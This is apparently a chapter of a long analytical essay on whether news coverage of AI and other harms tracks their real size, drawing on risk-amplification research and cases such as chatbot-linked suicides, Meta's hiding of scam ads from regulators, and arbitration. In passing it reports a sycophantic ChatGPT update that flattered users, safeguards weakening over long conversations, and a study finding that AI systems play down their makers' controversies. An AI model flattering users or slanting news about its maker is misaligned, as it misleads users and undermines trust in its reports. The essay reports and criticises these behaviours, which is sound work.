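Lawsuits are not a random sample. Roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each had one crisis conversation, even the sound safeguards would fail about once a week. Lawyers looking for a failure would then find one whether the safeguards were sound or faulty, so the public would learn almost nothing about the quality of the safeguards from the mere existence of a case.

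The details of the failure can still be informative. If a chatbot recommends a hotline on the first day but stops after weeks of conversation, engineers can test whether it treats other users the same way. At Three Mile Island, the useful information was that operators had trusted a misleading instrument, because people running other reactors could check for the same problem. The strongest version of the argument therefore relies much more on what an investigator can learn from a case than on how many cases reach the newspapers.

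### The study of 128 hazard events

Ortwin Renn and colleagues, several of whom had helped write the 1988 framework paper, tested some of these ideas in 1992. They assembled a database of 128 hazard events, most from roughly the previous decade. For each event they recorded the physical consequences, including casualties and the number of people exposed, and counted the press stories about it. Students rated how they perceived the events and how they would respond. Panels of experts judged the social and economic impact.

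Renn and colleagues compared events with one another and found that coverage was roughly proportional to physical impact. This counts against the view that reporters ignore the size of a harm. It does not contradict the finding that newspapers neglected disease in favor of homicide, because heart disease kills people one at a time, at home or in a hospital, and hardly ever produces an event.

Their other results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise perfectly in step, −1 means one falls perfectly in step as the other rises, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation the two quantities have in common.

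| Quantities compared | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed and students' dread | 0.48 | About 23% |
| Casualties and students' dread | 0.18 | About 3% |
| Number of press stories and socioeconomic impact | 0.67 | About 45% |

Students tended to dread events that had exposed many people, but the number killed or injured made little difference. This would make sense if they read events as warnings, since people who were exposed but escaped harm might be hurt next time. But they may simply have found it easier to imagine themselves among a large exposed population than among a few casualties. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. Either way, a fault in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would cause far more dread than the number of known victims would explain.

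The correlation of 0.67 means that heavily covered events usually had large social and economic effects. Coverage may have contributed to those effects, for example by frightening customers away, but large effects also give reporters more to write about. The experts judged impact partly from news reports, so a heavily covered event could have looked more damaging to them simply because they had more to read.

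The amount of coverage had no direct link to what the students said they would do about an event, though it could still have influenced them indirectly by changing how they perceived the risk. The result counts against the idea that heavy coverage directly prompts people to act.

Students are also not typical of the public, and saying what one would do is different from doing it. The choice of events is a bigger problem, because it leaves out the most strongly attenuated hazards. Radon, for example, causes no accidents, so a database of events cannot show how society treats it. All 128 events also happened before social media.

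*Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an earlier analysis of the same database, concluded that amplification substantially shaped the consequences of events and was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks. Public reactions are therefore not random, but they may still be unreasonable, since people can respond consistently to things that don't matter.

### What the chatbot deaths revealed

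People outraged by the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine drew several conclusions about the products. Three go beyond the individual cases: that safeguards fail in long conversations, that the fault lies in a design every user shares, and that companies ignored warnings from their own staff. Public evidence supports some of these much better than others.

#### Safeguards in long conversations

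On the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violated its safeguards many messages later. The company also said that its classifiers, the programs that determine which responses to block, rated some messages as less serious than they were.

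Raine's conversations were very long. According to his parents' complaint, as reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, ChatGPT mentioned suicide to him 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. OpenAI's admission makes the lawsuit's description of the product more credible, and it also applies to people who have never sued. It does not prove that the weakness contributed to Raine's death, which the company denies causing.

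OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time" and had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to speak sooner. So the company had at least part of this information before the lawsuit, and the deaths led it to tell the public earlier.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model could also now use short notes about warning signs from a user's earlier chats, because a request that seemed harmless on its own might look different alongside them. OpenAI called the problem a "difficult,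 long-term challenge".

These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which changed between the two announcements, and OpenAI has not published the baseline for the 50% figure. They do not measure how often ChatGPT still fails in real conversations of that length. But OpenAI probably would not have spent nine months repairing the weakness described in the complaint if it did not exist.

#### A fault shared by every user

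A chatbot company can expose all its users to the same fault at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT and that a single default personality could not suit all of them.

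OpenAI released that update two weeks after Raine died, so it could not have harmed him. But the company has admitted to broader problems with the same model. In August 2025 it said there had been rare instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

Later tests suggest that the model that replaced it had similar weaknesses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult examples, with scores from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance. The score on messages about self-harm intent started higher, at 0.874, and rose to 0.933.

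OpenAI launched the August version before it had written the mental health and emotional reliance tests, so it did not know these scores at the time. The scores support a more precise criticism than the one most people heard, that the company had prepared much better for users who openly said they wanted to hurt themselves than for users who were losing touch with reality or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Every user had the same model with the same weaknesses, but only some users were vulnerable to them.

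#### Warnings from staff

The evidence that companies ignored internal warnings is weaker. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI says it decided to launch despite the testers' concerns. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust its automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions.

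This shows that OpenAI released a faulty product despite its testers' unease. But the testers were worried about tone and style, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they foresaw a danger to suicidal users. Google's engineers did foresee one in 2020, but Google responded by holding Meena back. Garcia's case was settled without establishing what Character.AI's founders knew after they left Google, which is the important question about that company. Florida has accused OpenAI of suppressing safety warnings, but the accusation has not been proven.

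### Whether a signal can be wrong

If any accident can be a sign of worse to come, defenders of outrage can justify almost any reaction after the fact. They can call even a small accident a warning, then credit public anger if nothing further happens or blame public indifference if something does. Because this argument fits every outcome, it gives no reason to prefer one reaction to another.

People who complain of excessive outrage face the same difficulty. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* recalls that the sociologist Arie Rip asked of the framework how anyone knows that a risk is being amplified. Without a benchmark, the claim that a hazard attracts too much attention is only an opinion, and so is the claim that it attracts too little or about the right amount.

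The best answer is to treat a signal as a prediction. Someone who reads an event as a warning should be able to say what it warns of, and investigators can then check whether that is true. After Three Mile Island, people inferred that operators could not reliably tell what their reactor was doing, and they were right. People also inferred that Apple's credit card discriminated against women, but as far as New York's regulator could tell, it did not. Both reactions were understandable at the time.

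By this standard, the claims behind the outrage over chatbot deaths were right about long conversations and partly right about a shared fault. The claims about ignored suicide warnings remain unconfirmed. The claim that chatbots increase the total number of suicides is also unconfirmed, because nobody has done the large comparison of users and non-users needed to test it.

The test is harder to apply when people draw opposite conclusions from one event. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, American newspapers presented the accident as an isolated natural disaster, while German ones discussed energy policy and the alternatives to nuclear power. *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* (Bearth and Siegrist, 2022) describes how Germany then sped up its withdrawal from nuclear energy. It closed its last reactors in 2023. Much of the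 evidence that could have shown whether this reaction was justified is now unavailable, because nobody can observe how safely the reactors would have run.

Investigators also look hardest where people are angriest, and a determined search will find faults in almost any complicated product. Finding a fault in ChatGPT is more informative if similar searches of other chatbots find none. If they all have the same fault, the signal was accurate but is little evidence about OpenAI in particular. Even when a signal is confirmed, how strongly to respond depends on how many people the fault endangers and what it would cost to fix.

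### Whether distrust is a defect

Much outrage about AI products consists of distrust of the companies that make them. Risk managers often treat this distrust as a problem to fix. Bearth and Siegrist, who study consumer behavior at ETH Zurich, think the social amplification framework encourages this attitude. They read it as assuming that the public exaggerates risks experts consider minor and neglects risks experts consider urgent. That assumption implies that someone knows the right level of concern and that the public ought to trust that person.

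They call the result the "trust deficit model". It resembles an older belief, which most researchers have abandoned, that people fear technologies only because they lack knowledge. Once experts could no longer blame ignorance for public resistance, some blamed a lack of trust instead.

The evidence available to Bearth and Siegrist did not show a general collapse of trust. In a 2017 European survey, trust in the national government had risen or held steady in most countries. American surveys found that confidence in scientists was stable but trust in political institutions was still declining, and that Americans believed trust had fallen further than it had. These surveys are several years old and cover trust in governments, journalists and scientists, but not in AI companies.

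More trust is not always better either. A review of research on floods and earthquakes found that people who trusted the authorities more were less willing to take precautions, because they expected the authorities to protect them. Officials who fear losing trust can also make poor decisions. Bearth and Siegrist suggest that German politicians changed their position on nuclear power after Fukushima partly because they feared losing voters' trust shortly before elections. Bearth and Siegrist would rather the public learn skepticism, so that people can judge for themselves which sources deserve trust.

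Their criticism is fair to much writing about risk, but less so to the framework itself. The 1988 paper denied that there was a "true" risk, and the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues says that distrust of experts can raise or lower people's perception of a risk. Bearth and Siegrist also need a standard of their own. They warn that social media helps sources "without the necessary competences", and identifying those sources requires some idea of who is competent and what is true.

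Distrust, like any other signal, can be judged by whether it turns out to be correct. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to steer people who talk about hurting themselves toward help. A parent who doubted in 2024 that this would still work after months of conversation could not have proved it, but the company's own statement later showed the doubt was reasonable.

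## The view that interested parties decide which harms are seen

OpenAI knew before the public did that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it chose when to say so. Some people think choices like this explain uneven attention to harms better than psychology does. In their view, a harm stays obscure when the people who could expose it would lose by doing so, and becomes a scandal when somebody gains from the publicity. Companies hold most of the evidence and usually prefer to avoid attention, while lawyers, campaigners, politicians and competitors often benefit from it. Vividness matters less on this account, because even a shocking case can't frighten people unless they hear about it.

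### Control over the evidence

A company that runs a chatbot can search millions of conversations for signs of harm, while outsiders see only what users, courts or the company make public. OpenAI chose to produce and publish its October 2025 estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and its competitors had no duty to do the same.

Even large news organizations struggle to get such data. In September 2025 *The New York Times* and other newspapers asked a federal judge to make OpenAI show how its models help fake news outlets generate articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025). The newspapers could see that these outlets were multiplying but could not tell which ones used ChatGPT.

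OpenAI has cited its users' privacy in response to some demands for data. In the same litigation, it resisted handing over 20 million ChatGPT conversations until a judge ordered it to produce them with identifying details removed. The concern is reasonable, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. But a company can publish totals without revealing individual conversations, as OpenAI did for conversations involving suicidal thoughts.

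Regulators have more power than reporters to get information from companies. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) describes how the Federal Trade Commission demanded details from seven companies about how they build, test, safeguard and make money from their chatbots. The agency may learn a good deal that the public never sees.

#### Meta's scam ads

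The clearest record of a company managing what outsiders could find comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Criminals buy ads on both platforms for fraudulent investments and for products that celebrities appear to endorse in AI-generated fakes. Reuters reviewed internal documents about these ads for an investigation. Carrier Management (2025) published a version on December 31, and Interaksyon published a fuller one a week later as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

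In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff noticed that Japanese regulators judged the company by searching the Ad Library, its public database of ads. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scams, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that the aim was to make problematic ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in other countries.

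Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters there was nothing misleading about this, because the company had removed the ads from its platforms and not just from the library. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The deletions protected some people. But staff had concentrated on the ads regulators were likely to look for, so regulators could no longer infer much from a clean search result about the ads they had not thought to search for.

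Meta had strong financial reasons to avoid the rule. Its staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or nearly $8 billion based on 2024 revenue. Meta complied in Taiwan after regulators there threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad.

Taiwan's government says ads for investment scams then fell by 96% and ads that impersonated people by 94%, although it had also taken other measures, such as building an AI system to scan Meta's ads. In Meta's tests, the immediate drop in places that required verification was smaller, at up to 29%, and its software showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries.

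An earlier Reuters report in TribLive described Meta's efforts since 2021 to measure abuse on its platforms. Stone called the documents selective, but they suggest that the public lacked figures on this fraud because Meta did not release them. By contrast, nobody seems to have compiled figures on the harm from wrong medical advice.

### Arbitration and confidential settlements

Companies can also move disputes out of public view. A mother using the name Jane Doe testified at the Senate hearing of September 16, 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She had sued Character.AI over harm to her son. The company argued that terms of use he had "supposedly signed" at 15 capped its liability at $100, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*, and the case moved to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial.

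Doe suspected that Character.AI wanted to keep her son's story out of public view, according to an Ars Technica report quoted on Slashdot. She said the company forced her into arbitration and then refused to take part. The company denied pushing for a maximum payout of $100 in her case. Doe told the story to the Senate, so if the company did hope to keep it quiet, it failed.

Character.AI's terms also bar users from joining class actions, though users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days, according to the tracking service ConductAtlas. OpenAI has a similar clause. In November 2025 a cyberattack on Mixpanel, an analytics company, allegedly exposed information from OpenAI accounts, and customers sued both companies. OpenAI asked the court to send the customers to individual arbitration. They dropped their claims before responding to the request, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

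Companies generally defend arbitration as quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and for someone with a small claim it may be. The disadvantage for everyone else is that a hundred customers with the same complaint may never find out about one another.

Settlements keep evidence out of view at a later stage. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia, and Snap and TikTok separately settled a young woman's lawsuit accusing social media companies of designing addictive products. *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Snap's terms were confidential and that TikTok settled hours before jury selection. Her claims against Meta and YouTube continued toward trial. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts the chatbot companies' decision to settle with the social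 media companies' willingness to fight.

Companies may settle to avoid publicity, since a trial can bring out internal emails and sworn testimony, but they may also settle to avoid the expense. Verdicts in social media cases had come to $375 million by June 2026, according to Stan. Families have their own reasons to settle, such as privacy or the strain of a trial.

Confidential terms do not always silence the people who accept them. The public lost the evidence that a trial would have produced, but Duffy reported that Character.AI and the families' law firm said in a joint statement that the families would "continue their education and advocacy efforts".

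### How bad news gets lost inside a company

Executives may be unaware of a harm that their own employees know about. The sociologist William Freudenburg thought this happened routinely in large organizations, without any cover-up. In *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (1992), he gave the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Technical staff had warned against launching in cold weather, but NASA's top officials said they had never heard about the warning.

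Freudenburg illustrated the problem with some arithmetic. Suppose the correlation between what an employee knows about an issue and what her supervisor knows is 0.7. If each level learns only from the one below, the correlation shrinks with every step:

- after two steps, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- after seven steps, 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08

The 0.7 is an assumption, and real executives have other sources, including newspapers. But Freudenburg thought the loss would be worse for bad news. An employee who warns of an accident that may never happen risks a reputation for raising false alarms. Preventing the accident is also likely to require something her superiors don't want, such as a delay.

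Some dangers are not the responsibility of any one department. In 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The airline's navigation staff had changed the destination coordinates in the plane's computer, but it was nobody's job to tell the pilot.

A good safety record can lead managers to cut safety work, which looks like a waste of money as long as nothing goes wrong. They keep cutting until an accident shows that they have cut too much. Freudenburg called this the "atrophy of vigilance". More than 8,000 tankers had used the Alaskan port of Valdez without a catastrophe before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. During those years, the Coast Guard cut its radar staff at the port from 60 to 36, and the company that ran the oil terminal disbanded its emergency response team.

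Meta's documents include a warning that may have been lost before it reached the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Staff prepared briefing notes for him saying that if Meta verified advertisers in only one country, the scams would move to others. Neither Reuters nor Stone could determine whether he saw the notes. Meta's policy staff planned to announce universal verification in 2025, but the company's leaders changed their minds, for reasons not given in the documents. The leaders may have known about the harm and decided that preventing it cost too much.

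The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is an example of complacency rather than filtering, because the people who decided to launch it knew that testers were uneasy about it.

If Freudenburg is right, companies sometimes stay silent about AI harms without anyone deciding to conceal them, so an investigator looking for an order to do so would not find one. Interests still matter, because employees can usually guess which news their superiors would rather not hear.

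### Lobbying and election money

Freudenburg also thought that industry had far more money and expertise than its opponents. Companies employed lobbyists and scientists full time, while local opponents raised money with bake sales and car washes. He cited an analysis in which research that helped industry produce things received at least 20 times as much funding as research on the damage those things might do.

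AI and social media companies use that advantage. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that "skillful negotiations" had led Hong Kong to relax rules that would have forced the company to verify financial advertisers. Meta's staff had instead helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, and had coordinated with Google, which also signed it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and Google said it had signed of its own accord. The lobbyist may have exaggerated this achievement to impress their employer. The Hong Kong regulators involved said they did not have the authority to require verification.

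Election spending is easier to see. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors backed a new political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. That November the group announced it would oppose Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored a New York bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It said it wanted one national standard instead of differing state laws.

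Some of the money comes from companies that want more regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Such spending could decide whether a legislature makes companies disclose harms, but it is a bad way to keep a particular harm quiet, because a campaign against a politician draws attention to the politician's cause.

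### People who gain from publicity

Critics of AI companies have wealthy backers too. In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter had a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career journalists to work in newsrooms. One of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, warns about the risks of AI and was among the groups mentioned in the story. NBC added a disclosure. Another Tarbell funder manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

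The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused the donors of paying reporters to amplify the donors' concerns. Tarbell replied that it never directs coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. According to Tani, OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself, and some fellows have written favorably about AI. Donors can still influence coverage without editing any article, because a newsroom that is given a free reporter on one subject will publish more about that subject.

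Lawyers benefit from publicity because it brings new clients and pressures defendants. In its October 2026 press release, Tech Justice Law credited its first suits against Character.AI with "raising public awareness of chatbots' real-world harms" and said its work had also focused government attention on harmful AI products. Radu Lelutiu, whose firm joined two of the new cases, called them evidence that "the AI arms race must be stopped", although a verdict on what happened to three ChatGPT users could not establish that.

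In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers in the copyright litigation of citing a study without disclosing that they had paid for it. OpenAI says they withdrew the study after the court granted a motion it filed in September 2026.

Campaign groups sometimes work with the companies they criticize. Common Sense Media, which publishes ratings of media and technology for parents, sent a witness to the September 2025 hearing. His statement, *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), summed up the group's work as "We Rate, Educate, and Advocate". Parents who worry about chatbots have more use for its ratings. But the group has partnered with OpenAI since 2024, and in January 2026 the two jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on children's safety.

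Politicians advertise their part in drawing attention to AI harms. The day after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley's office published *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), which presented the parents' testimony as the senator's exposé. James Uthmeier's office called Florida's suit "First-in-the-Nation" in the title of its press release, five months before he stood for election.

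Competitors can also publicize harms. In January 2026 Elon Musk told his followers on X not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, in response to a post that linked it to several deaths. Musk owned a rival chatbot, Grok, and was suing OpenAI and its executives for $134 billion, a figure reported in *The AI Sector’s Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026). Governments were then investigating sexual images that Grok had produced. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that Musk had complained on other occasions that ChatGPT was too restrictive, and brought up deaths in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

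Accusations can be true even when the people making them have these motives. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged the weakness that their lawyers would rely on. But self-interest can explain which accusations find a sponsor. Lawyers need a defendant who can pay and senators need a company whose name voters know, and victims of voice-cloning gangs can rarely offer either.

### Criti-hype

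Alarm can also help the companies it is aimed at. Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued this in a 2021 essay about what he called "criti-hype". For instance, a company boasts that its product can influence anybody, and a critic replies that this is terrible. The critic has accepted the company's claim and disputes only whether such influence is good, so investors hear from both that the product works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to predictions of catastrophe from AI, suggesting that people make them "when they're selling something".

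The argument fits some claims about chatbot deaths better than others. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law said OpenAI's models "are designed to manipulate users' emotions", which implies that the company is very skilled. The argument fits less well with the charge that safeguards fail in long conversations, because such a failure would be an ordinary defect and would not impress investors.

NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a related complaint Vinsel made in 2024, that critical scholars prefer to study the latest hyped technologies, which few people use yet, over those that already cause harm. If he is right, criti-hype also leads to attenuation, because researchers who study the imagined powers of future AI have less time to study the software that turned down Mary Louis.

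But many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to be free to talk about its dangers. Garcia had no product to sell either. The warnings have also led to restrictions that a company trying to sell AI would not want. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, and European Union law allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for makers of general-purpose models that break its rules. Large companies may be able to afford paperwork that small competitors can't, as a defender of Vinsel could argue, but that does not explain why a company would want to lose its youngest customers.

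In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer criticize the focus on hype for a different reason. They think it "falls woefully short" as an account of what is happening, and they mention people who lost visas because AI tools flagged something they had said. A system can ruin someone's life even if it doesn't work as well as its maker claims.

### The interests of news owners

News organizations have money at stake both in deals with AI companies and in lawsuits against them. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker from the public relations trade. The tracker also lists *The New York Times*, CNN and USA Today Co. among the publishers suing AI companies. OpenAI agreed to pay for the launch of thirteen local newsletters at Axios, according to Columbia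 Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI*.

*The New York Times*, by contrast, had spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court by July 2026, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, has urged the whole profession to resist. In Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*, he calls the profession "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in responding to what he regards as the companies' abuses. An opponent can also become a partner, as the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* did when it settled its suit against OpenAI with a commercial deal, according to Tobitt (2026), *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.

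Publishers may also hope that a license will bring them readers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* that ChatGPT cited news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals an average of 10.2 times each in June 2026, compared with 6.9 times for other publishers' pages. The deals may not be the cause, since OpenAI probably preferred to sign publishers whose work was already widely cited. But an editor who believes the deals increase citations has one more reason not to offend OpenAI.

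Ownership can create a more direct conflict of interest. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cites reporting that *The Washington Post* published editorials and guest columns in favor of building data centers, often without clearly disclosing that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder of Amazon, which operates many data centers. In 2026, OpenAI bought the online talk show TBPN and promised to respect the show's editorial independence.

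Owning a publication does not guarantee an audience, though. Futrelle recalls that Andreessen Horowitz launched Future, an optimistic technology magazine, in 2021 and that it closed less than a year and a half later.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether licensing deals or lawsuits change how news organizations cover AI harms. The nearest evidence is about car safety recalls. In *Newspapers report on car safety recalls less when manufacturers advertise more* (2020), Graham Beattie, Ananya Sen and colleagues examined more than 13,600 articles about recalls, published by 115 American newspapers between 2000 and 2014. The more advertising a manufacturer had bought from a newspaper in the previous two years, the less likely the newspaper was to report its recalls, and the fewer articles it published when it did. The effect was stronger for recalls involving more cars or more severe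 defects, and competition between newspapers seemed to reduce it.

That is worrying because readers most need to know about severe defects. The pattern may not carry over to AI, though. A carmaker can stop advertising next month, while an AI company's license often guarantees a publisher payments for years, so the publisher has less to fear from a critical story. A publisher that is suing an AI company has an incentive to run critical stories. Researchers could test for both effects by comparing how outlets that signed licenses, sued or did neither covered the same events, such as the Raine suit, and by checking whether coverage changed after an outlet signed or sued.

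Individual journalists have criticized their employers' partners. Damon Beres of *The Atlantic* called his magazine's deal with OpenAI a "devil's bargain", and Bryan Walsh of Vox was similarly skeptical, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023 and still covered Florida's suit against the company. These examples show that the partners don't have total control over coverage, but we can't learn from them which stories editors decided not to pursue.

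Coverage can also favor companies that have not paid for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that stories about products dominated, especially in specialist technology outlets. It linked uncritical reporting to reliance on company sources and a shortage of journalists with the expertise to write about AI.

People now get news from chatbots, including news about the companies that make them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies. The researchers chose stories by having a language model score news items for relevance to ten AI companies, possible damage to a company's reputation and how controversial they were. If the finding holds up, an AI company can weaken bad news about itself without influencing the press. It may do so by accident, since a model could pick up such a bias from its training data.

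### Whether anyone produced the silence

A company can benefit from silence about a harm without having caused that silence. Radon has no manufacturer to hide its dangers, but most Americans in the 2024 survey had not tested their homes. Applicants turned down by screening software would know little about it even if its sellers were completely open, because most would never think to ask.

The theory can also explain whatever happens. Almost every AI harm involves a company that would rather avoid publicity and a lawyer or campaigner who might want it. A supporter of the theory can credit the company if the harm stays obscure, and the lawyer or campaigner if it becomes a scandal. The theory therefore needs separate evidence that somebody's actions made the difference.

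Internal documents can provide some of this evidence. They would have to show that a company knew about a harm and acted to stop others from learning about it, and that others would otherwise have found out. Meta's documents come close, because they show that its staff knew about the scam ads and wrote down whom they wanted to keep from finding them. It is less certain that the cleaner search results changed Japan's decision, since the ministry responsible declined to comment. The claim that Character.AI used arbitration to hide the story of Doe's son rests on her own suspicion. Leaked documents are also a biased sample, because employees leak the ones that embarrass a company and journalists publish the most striking.

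Comparing companies with and without disclosure duties would be a better test. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars, but chatbot makers have no general duty to report suicides. Cars and chatbots differ in too many other ways for that comparison to be strong evidence.

California's law on companion chatbots offers a closer test. From July 2027, companies subject to the law must tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Researchers could check whether these figures reveal a much larger problem than the companies had voluntarily disclosed, and whether news coverage of those companies then rises compared with coverage of similar services outside the law. If the figures do reveal a larger problem and reporters ignore them, secrecy was probably not the reason for the earlier lack of coverage. A company that gets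 better at noticing distress will also report more referrals, so higher figures may not mean a larger problem.

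## Does news coverage follow the size of the harm?

People who think vivid cases distort priorities expect coverage to depend more on how dramatic an event is than on how much harm it does. Those who think outrage carries information expect heavy coverage of events that expose a fault, including some that hurt nobody. If interested parties steer attention, stories should appear where somebody has filed a lawsuit or issued a press release. Testing these predictions requires a measure of each harm's size that doesn't come from the news. Most consumer AI harms have no good measure of this kind, and some critics of the social amplification framework doubt that the question has an answer even in principle.

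### Whether anyone can measure amplification

An audio engineer can calculate how much an amplifier boosts a signal because she can measure the input. Kasperson and colleagues had denied that risks have a comparable undistorted input. Steve Rayner and Arie Rip objected to their framework in the same 1988 issue of *Risk Analysis* that published it. According to Kasperson and colleagues' 2022 review, Rayner complained that the framework treats the experts' description of a risk as correct and any later change to it as distortion.

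Dominic Duckett, a risk researcher, took up the objection in a 2019 essay for the James Hutton Institute in Scotland. He asked whether an amplified risk is "louder or riskier". If it is louder, a researcher can count tweets about the Zika virus but still cannot say how many would be too many. If it is riskier, because publicity has ripple effects, the word explains little, since neglected risks can also get worse. London's Grenfell Tower was no safer in the years when few people paid attention to its fire risk. Duckett also thinks that, in practice, calling a risk "amplified" discredits the people who worry about it.

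Other critics questioned how the framework portrays the audience. In a study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Judith Petts, Tom Horlick-Jones and Graham Murdock examined British newspaper and television reports on risk from the first half of 1999 and how the public interpreted them. Their 2001 report, *Social amplification of risk*, found that people combined the news with personal experience and other knowledge rather than passively absorbing it, and that journalists tried to reflect their audience's concerns. They concluded that the framework raised useful questions but did not explain the media coherently.

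A companion project (HSE, 2002) tracked the language of risk stories as they built up, peaked and declined. Its findings suggested that researchers may have to study amplification topic by topic, in which case no single figure could describe how much the press amplifies risk.

The framework's defenders reply that it was never meant to be a theory and does not have to make predictions to be useful. It helps researchers organize what they know about a hazard and suggests hypotheses to test. Kasperson and colleagues concede that it is "not measurable", and mention that researchers could treat the spread and repetition of a message as amplification in itself. That is easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether anyone overreacted, since a million people might share an accurate tornado warning.

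Busby and Duckett proposed instead to drop the experts' baseline and study why people consider one another's reactions excessive or too weak. This avoids Rayner's objection, but it means no longer asking whether coverage matches harm.

In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and wrote that a full theory should explain why some risks are amplified more than others. Their 2022 review still lists this as an open question. One study it describes found that the framework helped organize the history of the opioid crisis but couldn't show whether society had responded appropriately.

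Anyone can check whether driverless taxis get more coverage per injury than human drivers by counting the articles and injuries for each, without knowing the "true" level of risk. Whether coverage *should* follow injuries is a separate question, and someone who cares more about consent or signal value may think it shouldn't.

### What AI coverage contains

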